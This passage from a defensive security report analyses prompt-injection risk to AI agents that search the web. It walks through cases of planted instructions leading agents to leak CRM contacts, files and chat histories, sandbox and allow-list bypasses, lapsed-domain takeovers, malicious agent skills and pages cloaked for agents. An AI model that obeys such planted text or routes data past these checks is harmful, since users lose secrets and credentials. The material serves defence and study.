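Still, the shortage of confirmed victims is some evidence that large losses are not common. Security vendors are searching hard for these attacks, and a confirmed victim would help them sell their products. If agents were losing large sums to planted instructions every week, some vendor would probably have traced a case by now. The most likely explanation is that attacks are still uncommon and mostly crude, and that many of the agents they reach either ignore them or can't do much harm.

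### What the rates mean for one agent

Suppose each search has a 1% chance of exposing an agent to a planted instruction, the agent obeys 5% of the planted instructions it sees, and it makes 50 searches. These round numbers are illustrative. The 1% is within AIR's range, although much of what AIR counted was probably not planted instructions. The 5% is between the low rates for crude injections and the high rates for disguised text.

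If the searches are independent, the chance of at least one exposure is

1 − (1 − 0.01)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 39%

and the chance that the agent obeys at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 2.5%.

The second result depends heavily on the compliance rate. It falls to 0.3% with the 0.6% rate for the closed models that summarised pages, and rises to 26% with the 61% rate for the disguised coding attack.

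Searches are not independent in practice. An agent stuck on one error will search for it several times in slightly different words and see many of the same pages. Exposure also varies by subject. A developer of cryptocurrency software probably encounters more malicious pages than someone writing a school timetable. The following table holds average exposure at 1% and compliance at 5%, and varies only how the risks are correlated.

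| Assumption about the 50 searches | Agents exposed at least once | Agents that obey at least once |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 39% | 2.5% |
| Same results every time, but the model decides afresh | 1% | 0.9% |
| Same results and same decision every time | 1% | 0.05% |
| One agent in ten faces 10% exposure, the others none | 10% | 2.2% |

In the last row, nearly every agent in the unlucky tenth is exposed, and 22% of them obey at least once. The average therefore understates the risk for a developer in that group.

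The expected number of obeyed instructions is the same in every row of the table. A thousand agents that make 50 searches each will obey about 25 instructions on average, because averages add up whether or not the searches are independent. The rows differ in how those 25 are spread across agents. With independent searches, they involve almost 25 different agents. In the third row, an average of one agent in 2,000 obeys, but it obeys 50 times.

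Agents that use the same model also tend to fail together. If a page's wording works on one agent, it will probably work on others that open the page while handling a similar request. An attacker who takes over the top result for a common question could quickly compromise many agents that had gone months without meeting anything harmful. A benchmark that weights every query equally can't measure this risk.

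The calculation also uses the same 5% for all 50 searches. But an agent that saves a planted instruction to memory, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, can read it again without searching. If the attacker rewrites the page between visits, an agent that refused the original instruction may obey an improved version.

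## Allow-lists and domain reputation: what they assume and where they fail

A company that can't rely on its agents to refuse planted instructions can try to limit the addresses they reach, using controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. An allow-list restricts an agent to listed addresses. Domain reputation is a risk score based on such things as a domain's age and history, and a filter blocks domains that score badly.

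A company can apply an allow-list at several points around an agent. A list on the fetch tool limits which pages the agent can read. A content security policy, like the one in the EchoLeak case, limits which hosts a chat app can load images from, and so restricts some of the ways data can leak. A list on a sandbox, the isolated environment where an agent runs commands, limits which hosts those commands can connect to.

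Each allow-list covers only its own kind of request. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the domain list for Claude Code's sandbox doesn't limit the fetch tool, and that the sandbox is off by default. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that the web search and fetch tools in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, also bypass its network limits. An administrator who permits five hosts may believe the agent can read only those five when it can still open pages across the web.

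### The argument for an allow-list

The reasoning behind an allow-list is simple. If an agent can contact only addresses that trustworthy organisations own, a stranger can't use the web to put text in front of it or to receive data from it. This conclusion needs five premises:

1. Each listed name still belongs to the organisation that owned it when someone added it to the list.
2. The software recognises the listed names correctly.
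3. The owner of a listed site controls everything published on it.
4. A permitted host handles the agent's data only on the user's behalf.
5. A permitted address doesn't lead to one that is off the list.

Since 2025, researchers have found counterexamples to each premise, all involving products or websites of large AI and software companies. They come from demonstrations and bug reports, not attacks on known victims.

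### A listed name may have a new owner

Noma Security's attack on Salesforce's agent, which leaked sales contacts through an image address, is known as ForcedLeak. Noma sells a security platform for AI agents and, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, had recently raised $100 million for it. The target was Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) gives the steps:

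1. The attacker fills in a form on a company's public website, where potential customers leave their details, and puts the planted instruction in the description field.
2. An employee asks the agent to process the new enquiry.
3. The agent reads the description, follows the instruction along with the employee's request, and looks up other people's details in the customer database.
4. The agent puts those details into the address of an image on the attacker's server.

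The planted instruction arrived through the form, and the lapsed domain only received the stolen data. In the Web Hole attack, a lapsed domain would deliver the instruction. Salesforce's content security policy would have blocked an image on an unlisted server, but one Salesforce-related domain on the policy's allow-list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. If a fetch tool's allow-list had included the same domain, the buyer could also have used it to publish instructions.

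Noma reported the flaw in July 2025. Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing a list of "Trusted URLs" for its agents' output. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* dates the enforcement to 8 September and notes that administrators had to add every external domain their agents needed.

Enforcing the list closed this leak, but the new list, like the old one, assumes that a domain still belongs to whoever owned it when it was added. If an administrator adds a business partner's domain and the partner later lets it lapse, the entry will still allow content from the next owner. To prevent this, whoever keeps the list should record who owned each domain when they added it, check the registrations regularly and delete entries that nobody needs. A company should also keep renewing its own old domains for as long as any list includes them, which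 costs only a few dollars a year for each.

### The software may match names wrongly

Claude Code has a list of well-known documentation sites that its fetch tool can open without asking the user. NIST's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a mistake in how Claude Code checked that list. The program used startsWith(), a function that tests only whether text begins with certain characters.

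The end of a hostname determines who controls it. The owner of python.org controls docs.python.org and any other name that ends in ".python.org". The owner of example.com can therefore create modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com. That name begins with a site on Claude Code's list, so it passed the check, although the listed site's owner has no control over it. An attacker could have created such a name for free under any domain they already owned. A planted link to it could have made the agent contact the attacker's server without the user's consent.

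OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) lists every version before 1.0.111 as affected. By the time the advisory appeared in February, users with automatic updates already had the fix. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10.

The safe method is to compare the whole hostname with the list. If an entry is meant to include subdomains, the software should check that the name ends with a dot followed by the listed domain. Without the dot, an unrelated domain that ends in the same letters would pass.

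Even a check on a hostname's ending can fail. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) describes a later flaw, also patched, in which a special character inside a hostname could make the sandbox's filter accept the name because it had a permitted ending, while the connection went to a different host. A program can avoid this by interpreting the address once and using that result for both the check and the connection. These are ordinary programming errors, and a company can fix them completely without making its list less useful.

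### Strangers may write on a listed site

Coding agents need access to sites where anyone can publish. *Policies*, the documentation for Docker's agent sandboxes, describes a "Balanced" setting that blocks everything except a starting list of permitted services, including code hosts, package managers, common cloud services and the interfaces of AI companies. An agent with this list could have downloaded Pandex's test packages and the attacker's projects in the HalluSquatting experiments, because they were on the same public services as everyone else's software.

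Sometimes the attacker can also collect the data on the permitted site. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use in their public code repositories. Anyone can submit a pull request to such a repository, which is a proposed change with a written description. Meged wrote a tidy bug report as the description. The agent read it, extracted some commands, got approval to run them and posted the output in the same public discussion, where he could read it.

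Anthropic's agent revealed secrets this way. Anthropic paid Meged for his reports and patched each hole, but he kept finding others. His last method needed no connection to his own server, so an allow-list would have had nothing to block. Google's advisory on the flaws in its Gemini CLI agent has the maximum severity score of 10. The agent was using the configuration that Google's documentation recommends for untrusted material, but the software failed to enforce one of the restrictions when it ran commands.

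Meged blames the way the software around the model combined two decisions. It approved a command because the command looked safe, and it published the output by default. Either decision could be reasonable on its own.

Narrower list entries solve part of the problem. A company can permit one organisation's repositories instead of all of GitHub. PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* advises Salesforce administrators to block images from a listed domain unless the agent needs them, and to avoid wildcards (entries that match many addresses at once) that would admit sites with user-written content. A wildcard for every hostname under a company's domain would also admit any hostname that an attacker had taken over through a dangling DNS record.

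Some filters can't apply such narrow entries. Anthropic explains that the built-in proxy for Claude Code's sandbox, which handles all the sandbox's traffic, filters by hostname and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. The proxy can identify a connection to GitHub, but HTTPS hides which repository is being requested. For the same reason, it can't distinguish between Amazon storage buckets with addresses on the same host. A fetch tool has the full address, so it can be more selective.

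Narrow allow-list entries wouldn't have stopped Meged either, because he posted in the vendors' own repositories. A company whose agent has to read strangers' messages can keep secrets out of the agent's reach, or require a person to approve what it posts.

### A permitted host may also serve the attacker

Two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork (not to be confused with Microsoft's Copilot Cowork) in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how planted text could make it send a user's files to an attacker. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork's commands could connect only to a short list of domains by default, to protect users against this kind of theft. But the list included Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use the company's services.

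The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* describes how PromptArmor disguised a Word document as an agent skill and hid an instruction in it in white, one-point type. When the user asked Cowork to analyse some files with the skill, the instruction told it to upload the largest file it could find to Anthropic's API, using the attacker's secret key. The network filter allowed the connection because it went to Anthropic. The API puts uploaded files in the account that the key belongs to, so the attacker could then download the file.

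PromptArmor had reason to expect the attack on Cowork to work. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), researchers had found the same weakness in Claude Code in October 2025, and PromptArmor complained that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files, although the product is meant to work with people's files. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic was preparing an update to restrict Cowork's access to files.

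Two months later, Luz used the same route to steal data from the ordinary Claude chat app (*Claudy Day*, 2026). Luz leads research at Oasis Security, which sells software for managing what agents can access. A link can open a new Claude chat with a message already filled in, and Luz found that certain HTML tags could hide extra instructions in that message. When the user pressed Enter on what looked like a harmless question, Claude also received hidden instructions to search the user's past conversations for sensitive information, write it to a file and upload the file with the attacker's key. The attack worked even if the user hadn't connected any extra tools or services.

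Anthropic has fixed the hidden-message flaw but was still working on the rest when Oasis last updated Luz's account in May 2026. Oasis Security's *Promptfiction Claude Desktop Technical Report* describes a later attack that used the same upload route on a default installation.

A complete fix has to check which account receives the data as well as which host. One option is to block the API entirely, as Docker's "Locked Down" setting does until someone permits it. Another is a proxy that decrypts requests and accepts only those with the user's own key. Anthropic could also refuse uploads from a user's sandbox to anyone else's account, since it runs both the sandbox and the API. Without such a check, attackers could receive stolen data through any permitted service where they can open an account, such as cloud storage.

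### A permitted address may lead somewhere else

Some websites have a page that forwards visitors to whatever address is written in the link. If the page doesn't check that address, anyone can write a link that begins at the trusted site and leads to their own. Security researchers call such a page an open redirect.

Luz found one on Anthropic's claude.com and used it to deliver the hidden message. Google checks the links in its advertisements by hostname, so an attacker could place a search advertisement that displayed a claude.com address. People who clicked it would arrive at a Claude chat with the attacker's message already filled in. Google's advertising tools would also let the attacker choose the audience by location, industry or even email address.

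In that attack the redirect misled a person, but a redirect could also get an agent past its allow-list. If the list includes a site with an open redirect, and the fetch tool checks only the first address, a planted link can take the agent to any page on the web.

A website's owner can fix an open redirect by forwarding visitors only to approved destinations. The developer of a fetch tool can't rely on every website to do that, so the tool should check each new address before requesting it. Claude Code's fetch tool already stops at a redirect to a different host.

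Checking redirects doesn't help if the permitted host fetches the other page itself, as the Microsoft Teams preview service did in EchoLeak. Web archives and online translators also show copies of other sites' pages under their own addresses, so permitting one of them is close to permitting the whole web. It is safest to leave such services off the list.

### How a reputation score works

An allow-list doesn't suit an agent whose job is to search the open web. Domain reputation is meant for that situation, because a filter can score a domain that nobody has listed.

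Companies that sell reputation scores base them on a domain's age, which sites link to it, and whether it has appeared on a blocklist, a list of domains known for abuse. Chiao and Gibbs, who work for the domain-data company Whois API, add the history of the domain's IP address, the reputation of its hosting company and the behaviour of neighbouring machines. They also point out that an agent has to look up a domain in the DNS before connecting, so a filter can refuse the lookup before any text from the page reaches the agent.

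Much of this evidence describes the domain's past, so it can mislead when the owner changes. Age is also weak evidence about a new domain's owner. The table shows how a score that relies mainly on age and history would treat five domains.

| Domain | Evidence the filter finds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed documentation site, bought by an attacker | Long, clean history and many links | Wrongly allowed |
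| Government or school site that an attacker has got into | Long, clean history under the same owner | Wrongly allowed |
| Attacker's new site | Almost none | Treated as suspicious or unknown |
| Honest project's new site | Almost none | Treated as suspicious or unknown |
| Former spam site, bought by an honest company | Past abuse | Wrongly blocked |

Attackers benefit most when reputation systems misjudge lapsed domains. ITPro's *Expired domains are a goldmine for hackers* reports that these systems may treat a re-registered domain more favourably than a brand-new one.

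Attackers also exploit domain reputations without buying a domain. Infoblox's *Domain Shadowing* (2026) describes criminals who gained access to respected domains, including those of governments and schools, and used them to promote illegal gambling sites in search results.

A filter that refused all new domains would also block many legitimate sites. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026) examined domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com. According to a summary that MacFie (2026) posted to an ICANN mailing list, more than 8.4 million of the nearly 85 million new domains, or about 10%, were on a blocklist by May 2026. Refusing all of them would have meant blocking about nine domains with no recorded abuse for every one on a blocklist. Some of the unlisted domains were probably malicious too, since blocklists miss a lot, but many would have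 belonged to ordinary new businesses and software projects. Coding agents often need such sites because their models' training data covers new software least.

MacFie also mentions that there were about 723,000 malicious registrations in January 2025, while the market grew by only 408,000 domains. Growth is the number of new domains minus the number people gave up, so it is much smaller than the number of new registrations. The figures therefore don't mean that most new domains were malicious.

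### One new registration in five

Infoblox, which sells DNS security products that block risky domains, found that previously used domains made up 20% of new registrations, or about 65,000 a day. Several outlets reported these figures in August 2026. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* and ITPro attribute them to Infoblox, while ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Found Buying Expired Domains to Use as Infrastructure for Cyberattacks* (2026) cites the news site Security Affairs.

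Infoblox keeps a record of every domain it has seen over many years, and it counts a newly registered domain as re-registered if the name is already in that record. It found an average of 50,400 re-registered domains a day under generic top-level domains, nearly 20% of all new registrations there. Including country-code domains raised the number to about 65,000 a day, still about 20% of new registrations.

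Infoblox's figures imply roughly 250,000 new registrations a day under generic top-level domains, and Interisle's total for 2025 works out at about 233,000 a day. The counts cover different periods but are close enough to suggest that Infoblox has the overall scale right. The share of re-registered names is harder to confirm. It may be higher than Infoblox's figure, because Infoblox can't recognise a former domain that it never saw in use.

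The share also varies by ending. ThaiCERT gives 28.9% for .net, 28.5% for .xyz and 24.5% for .com.

These figures count all re-registrations, not just malicious ones, so they include purchases by businesses, investors and owners who let a domain lapse by accident. Infoblox's best-documented criminal buyer is a group it calls Sable Squirrel, which controls more than 10,000 domains. According to Infoblox, the group uses them for illegal streaming and gambling sites, and uses some to control malware. At 65,000 a day, buyers re-register that many domains in under four hours. Renée Burton, who runs Infoblox's threat research, may well be right that used domains are riskier than the average new one, but the 20% figure isn't evidence for that claim.

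Infoblox also measured how soon attackers use the domains they buy. According to it-daily's *Inherited Trust as an Attack Tool*, 24% became active on the day of re-registration, 76% within a week and 94% within two weeks. A filter that distrusted every re-registered domain for its first two weeks would therefore cover the start of nearly all this activity. But attackers who knew about the rule could wait two weeks, losing little besides time and possibly the old site's place in search results.

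### Comparing the date of a link with the date of registration

Public registration records usually include a creation date. When a registry deletes an expired domain and someone else registers it, the new record has a new creation date. A program can use this to find out whether a domain has been through deletion since someone linked to it. If r is the domain's creation date and d is the earliest date on which the link is known to have existed, the program flags the domain when

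r > d.

Suppose a tutorial from 2019 links to a library's documentation site, but the site's domain has a creation date in March 2026. The tutorial's author can't have meant the site that is there now. A reputation filter might treat the domain as only a few months old or, if it keeps long records, as old and respectable. Comparing the creation date with the tutorial's date gives a clearer warning than either result, because it shows that the domain's current registration is newer than the link that made it seem trustworthy.

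The comparison also flags some domains that never had an earlier owner. If a document cites a made-up or misspelt domain and a stranger registers it later, the domain's creation date is later than the link's date. But an invented domain like those used in phantom squatting has no dated link, so the comparison may not be possible.

For an allow-list, d is the date when someone added the entry, so the check is easy to automate. It is harder to automate for search results, even when the search service supplies the date of each page's last update, as Anthropic's does. If the search engine hasn't visited the page since the domain changed hands, its stored date will be older than the new registration, and the program will flag the result. After the search engine's next visit, the stored date may be newer than the registration, in which case the program will no longer flag the result. The program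 would then need an older date, such as when the search engine first listed the page or a web archive first copied it.

The check can reveal only one kind of takeover, as this table shows.

| What happened | What the creation date shows |
|---|---|
| The registry deleted the domain and a stranger registered it | A date later than the link |
| The registrar auctioned the expired domain before deletion | Usually the original date, so no warning |
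| The owner sold the domain | Usually the original date, so no warning |
| An attacker used a dangling DNS record or an abandoned storage bucket | The date for a domain that hasn't changed hands, so no warning |
| An attacker broke into the site or its DNS account | The original date, so no warning |
| The owner built up a good site and then changed its content | The original date, so no warning |
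| The old owner lost the domain and registered it again | A date later than the link, so a false alarm |

The auction case is a serious gap, because a registrar is likely to auction the names that buyers want most. To cover it, a program would have to look for other changes, such as a new registrar, new DNS servers or a different hosting company, but these also happen when an honest owner changes suppliers. The check also doesn't work for some country-code domains, because their registries don't publish creation dates.

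A later registration date proves that the registration changed, but not that the new owner is dangerous. The domain in the ForcedLeak case would probably fail the check today, even though Salesforce has it back. About 65,000 domains are re-registered each day, so a filter that blocked every flagged domain would block many harmless sites. It would make more sense for the agent to treat a page on a flagged domain as coming from an unknown source and look for confirmation elsewhere before running any command from it.

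### What the two tools still achieve

An allow-list works best for an agent with a narrow job. An agent that can open only ten documentation sites can't open any of the 36 free domains in the Web Hole study unless one of them is on its list. Ten domain registrations are also few enough to check every day.

Allow-lists also make it harder to take data out. Expert Insights' *Claude AI Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal Chat Data Through Hidden Prompts* notes that Claude's sandbox blocked the usual routes in the Claudy Day attack. The attacker couldn't send the conversations to their own server and had to find a permitted service that would hold the data. Anthropic can close that route without redesigning the model, though there may be others. Pascal Geenens of the security company Radware, quoted in Tom's Hardware Italia's *ShadowLeak evolve e supera le difese di ChatGPT* ("ShadowLeak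 evolves and gets past ChatGPT's defences"), regards such safeguards as quick ways to stop a specific attack, not as a solution to prompt injection.

Reputation filters are better suited to agents that search widely. They can block domains already known for abuse, including the 8.4 million in Interisle's data, and they make it harder to use a new domain for an attack. Some criminals now pay heavily to avoid using a new one. Infoblox estimates, by extrapolation, that Sable Squirrel has spent more than $7 million on its roughly 10,000 domains, or about $700 each.

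That average probably overstates the cost of attacking an agent. Sable Squirrel wants domains that still attract many human visitors, and it has to outbid other buyers for them. A reputation filter might rate an obscure documentation site just as highly, and an attacker could buy its lapsed domain for the ordinary registration fee.

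## Inspecting the content: scans, later changes and pages that differ for agents

A lapsed documentation site can get past an allow-list or a reputation filter because both check the address. A company can also inspect the content, either by scanning a page or an agent skill before letting agents use it, or by running a classifier on each page as it arrives to look for planted instructions.

Scanning in advance relies on the agent later receiving the same content that the scanner examined. This fails if someone changes the content after the scan, or if a server sends the scanner one page and the agent another. Checking each page on arrival avoids both problems, but the classifier then has to recognise disguised instructions.

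### Content that changes after the scan

In June 2026 AIR, the company behind the Web Hole study, reported an experiment with a fake agent skill (The Hacker News, 2026). The skill offered to build a landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR submitted it to a GitHub collection of skills that had about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill then appeared under the collection's star count. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

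The skill's files contained no malicious instructions. They told the agent to install Stitch's development kit by following the documentation at an outside address that AIR owned. At first that address led to Google's real documentation. AIR tried scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into skills.sh, a public directory of skills run by Vercel, and all of them rated the skill safe. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the documentation with a page that told agents to download and run a script.

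One of those ratings, a "Pass", is public in Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an automated audit dated 2 May. The audit mentions that the skill has the agent install the development kit if it is missing, but treats this as part of the skill's normal function and does not identify the page behind the download as a danger. It warns of indirect prompt injection only through the user's answers to the skill's questions about their product.

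AIR's script sent the user's email address back to AIR, which counted about 26,000 agents this way, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed the number. AIR was launching its own marketplace of vetted skills and promoted it at the end of its report. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* argues that the method works whatever the true figure is, because the scanners examine only the submitted files.

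#### The skills.sh campaign

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a criminal campaign that used a similar method on skills.sh in the summer of 2026. The attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a nearly identical name, and the copied skills then appeared on skills.sh. Zenity sells security products for agents.

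| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a scan of the skills' files would have found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | The copied skills first showed installs on skills.sh | Exact copies of the real skills |
| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the copied project | Exact copies of the real skills |
| 11 July | The attacker put a new setup guide in seven folders | An instruction to download and run an unknown program |
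| 30 July | The attacker made the malware run whenever someone installed the copied project | The same malicious setup guide |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub removed the skills | Nothing |

Even after 11 July, each skill's main file described a legitimate task. It sent the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. The guide contained instructions to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. The program searched more than 100 locations on the machine for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, and sent what it found to the attacker.

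The skills had more than 1.7 million installs on skills.sh when they were removed. The number of victims is unknown and presumably much smaller. The counter doesn't identify unique users, the total combines installs of several skills from the same project, and an agent that never needed to install Paperclip might never have opened the guide.

The skills were harmless only briefly, but long enough to be listed and start gaining installs. On 11 July the directory's list of trending skills showed 46,600 installs for six of them, so most of the 1.7 million installs probably came later. For three weeks, people were installing skills whose files openly contained the malicious instruction. The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI that July, and researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. If skills.sh had scanned the skills again after each change, it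 might have caught the setup guide on the first day. Rescanning would not have caught AIR's skill, because none of its own files changed.

Vercel and GitHub acted within 12 hours of Zenity's report. But The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that copies can survive in other projects, and that anyone who installed a skill has to remove it by hand. Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages whose names someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks, and a scan will find nothing wrong with a package while it is empty.

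#### Abandoned skills

A stranger can also gain control of a skill after its author loses interest in it. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. Two of the marketplaces mostly list skills that other people store on GitHub. About 21,800 listed skills were no longer at their listed locations.

An outsider could have taken over seven abandoned GitHub projects in these listings. The projects accounted for 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installs. As with a lapsed domain, whoever took over a project would inherit the trust already placed in its address.

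### Pinning

The usual protection against later changes is pinning, which means accepting a resource only if it matches a recorded version or cryptographic hash. A hash function H turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing a single character of the file changes the string, and it is practically impossible to construct a different file with the same one. A reviewer who approves some content x<sub>0</sub> records H(x<sub>0</sub>). When the agent later receives content x, its software accepts it only if

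H(x) = H(x<sub>0</sub>).

A hash check works however the content came to change, including when a registrar auctions an expired domain or an attacker breaks into a live site. A check of the domain's registration date would miss both. A version number gives weaker protection than a hash because it helps only if nobody can replace the contents of a published version.

A user who had pinned the copied Paperclip skills to the files of 5 July would have kept the harmless documents after the change on 11 July, or received a warning that the new ones didn't match.

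Pinning the skill by its hash would not have worked against AIR's skill unless the reviewer had also pinned the outside documentation. Ory's *From Static Skill Scans to Runtime Agent Control*, a post by a company that sells access controls for agents, summarises AIR's view that a skill effectively includes every web page it refers to. Anthropic's documentation similarly warns about skills that fetch outside addresses. A reviewer could copy the linked documentation into the skill and delete the link, so that one hash covers everything. If the documentation contains links of its own, the reviewer has to decide how far to follow them.

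Pinning a resource also preserves any malicious code the reviewer missed and any security flaw the author has since fixed. Someone has to review each update and record a new hash, or the agent will keep using old software like the unmaintained MCP servers in the Glow Labs study.

These drawbacks are reasonable for code and for fixed documents such as the manual for one version of a library, but pinning doesn't suit live information. People look up a price, a service's status or a forum discussion because the answer may have changed, and a check that rejected every change would reject the information they wanted. Even an article whose text never changes can produce a new hash if the page around it contains the current date or a different advertisement.

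The coding agent from the beginning of the report had no recorded hash to check the library's documentation against, because it found the page through a search and nobody had reviewed it. The developer could restrict the agent to packages the project has already pinned, which would block the stranger's package. But the build failed because the library had a new name, so this rule would also block the correct replacement.

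### Pages that differ for agents

To use cloaking against agents, a server has to recognise them. Several kinds of evidence help:

- Each request normally includes a line called the User-Agent, in which the visiting software identifies itself. OpenAI and some other companies publish the names their agents use, partly so that website owners can choose whether to admit them.
- The request comes from an IP address. An address in a data centre suggests a program, while one on a home broadband network suggests a person.
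- At the start of an encrypted connection, the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports. The contents and order of the list often reveal which program is connecting.
- Code on the page can examine the browser. Tools for automating browsers often leave a setting switched on that marks the browser as automated, or report an unusual combination of fonts and screen size.
- A visitor that fills in a form instantly is probably not a person.

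*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how an attacker could create a "parallel-poisoned web" that only agents see. Zychlinski, who works for JFrog, a company that sells tools for managing and securing software packages, built a small internal website with a page of API documentation. People who opened the page saw ordinary documentation. When the server detected an agent, it sent a different page containing instructions to authenticate with a secret key stored on the user's machine, along with the command to retrieve the key.

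Zychlinski tested the site with the coding tool Cursor, using Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn. He reports that the attack succeeded in all cases. If the site then provided the real documentation, the agent could finish its task and the user would see nothing unusual. A user who opened the link to check it would find a harmless page.

The paper doesn't report the number of trials, and Zychlinski tested only one website and one coding tool, with models that newer ones have since replaced. The result is still striking because the page openly requested the key. The request resembled a normal login step, which may be why the models complied.

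Later research supports the claim that websites can recognise agents. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up websites that recorded every visitor's network connection, request and browser. Between January and May 2026 they sent six web agents to these sites, along with older automation tools and ordinary browsers for comparison. They could distinguish all six agents from people, and from one another, without observing repeated visits. Developers' attempts to disguise their agents often made the agents easier to detect. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) identifies agents in a similar way, but also uses the timing of their network traffic and how they interact with a page.

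These researchers want to help website owners control which bots use their sites, but an attacker could apply the same methods. Telling agents apart is particularly useful to an attacker who has found wording that works on one product and fails on others. Real examples of cloaking for agents already include Paul's alphabetical directory and some of the live sites that AIR found.

Cloaking also weakens an obvious improvement to skill scanners, which is to open every link in a skill and reopen it each week. That would have had a good chance of catching AIR's replacement page. But if the attacker's server identifies the scanner, perhaps from a security company's IP addresses, it can keep sending the original page to the scanner and the malicious one to everyone else.

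#### Fetching a page twice

One way to detect cloaking is to fetch each page twice, once as the agent and once as an ordinary browser. A program then compares the text of the two copies and flags anything that only the agent received. In Zychlinski's test, the program would have found a demand for a key in the agent's copy and plain documentation in the browser's.

The method works only if the server classifies the second visitor as a person. The results from Fayolle and colleagues suggest that a disguised agent is a poor choice for this visit, and that a real browser on a home or office network would be better. Even then, a server that receives two requests for the same obscure page within seconds, from the same network, may detect the comparison and send the harmless version to both. Making the second request later and from a different network would hide that the two are related, but the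 agent would have to wait.

Legitimate websites also send different pages to different visitors. Prices and languages vary by country, advertisements change with every visit, and some documentation sites give agents a plain-text version. A strict comparison would flag all of these differences, but a lenient one could miss an attack, because an attacker needs to change only the name of one package in an installation command.

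Fetching twice also can't detect malicious content that everyone receives. If AIR's server sent its replacement page to all visitors, the two copies would have matched. Fetching twice also misses text hidden from human readers, since both copies contain it.

A simpler option is to skip the comparison and give the agent the browser's copy, so that it reads what a person would have received. Zychlinski recommends something similar, that agents vary their identifying details to blend in with human visitors. This option has the same weakness, because a failed disguise may make the agent more conspicuous. There seems to be no published test of double fetching against sites that target agents, so its success rate is unknown.

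### Classifiers that look for planted instructions

A classifier checks text for attacks after the text has arrived. Some classifiers look for fixed phrases. Others are small language models, trained on examples of attacks and harmless text, that score each passage and flag it if the score is above a threshold. A third approach is to prompt a general-purpose model to assess whether the text contains an attack.

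Two rates describe how well a classifier works. The detection rate is the share of malicious texts that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text raises both. A classifier that flagged everything would be useless despite its detection rate of 100%, because its false-alarm rate would also be 100%.

The classifier also has to read the same text as the agent. If it receives only the page's visible words, it will miss an instruction in a code comment that the agent's tool passes on. For example, in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits put 100,000 blank lines between a skill's harmless opening and its malicious code. One of the two scanners at ClawHub, a marketplace for skills, cut the file short before reaching the malicious part. The other, which used a language model,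 also failed to flag the skill.

#### False alarms and disagreement

Scanners for agent skills provide the clearest recent evidence on false alarms. When Holzbauer and colleagues collected their data in early 2026, the marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The marketplaces list many of the same skills, so these large differences suggest that the scanners' standards vary widely.

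To estimate how many alarms were justified, Holzbauer and colleagues examined 2,887 flagged cases for which they had the surrounding GitHub project. They checked whether the project's documentation and code explained what the skill did, and considered the project's age, size and popularity. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

That doesn't prove the other 2,872 were harmless. The copied Paperclip skills came with a complete copy of the real project, so their documentation would have closely matched the surrounding code. The project's recent creation might have raised suspicion, but an attacker can wait or take over an old project. Even if the method missed several malicious skills for each one it found, the great majority of the alarms would still be false.

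*Inside the Skill Market* (2026) compares two scanners, VirusTotal and SkillSpector, on skills for software engineering. Both scanners flagged the same 19.6% of the skills, while VirusTotal alone flagged another 11.4% and SkillSpector alone another 17.3%. The scanners agreed more often than they would by chance, but only one of them flagged most of the flagged skills, partly because they look for different things. The skills that only SkillSpector flagged tended to have problems such as overly broad instructions or exposed credentials, which don't imply malicious intent.

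Some harmless skills also behave much like malware. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for Office documents can load separate code into another program as it starts, a technique that malware also uses. Anthropic apparently needs it to get around a restriction in its own sandbox. The language model in Cisco's scanner rated the issue as low risk based on the skill's explanation of this, but a malicious skill can include an explanation too.

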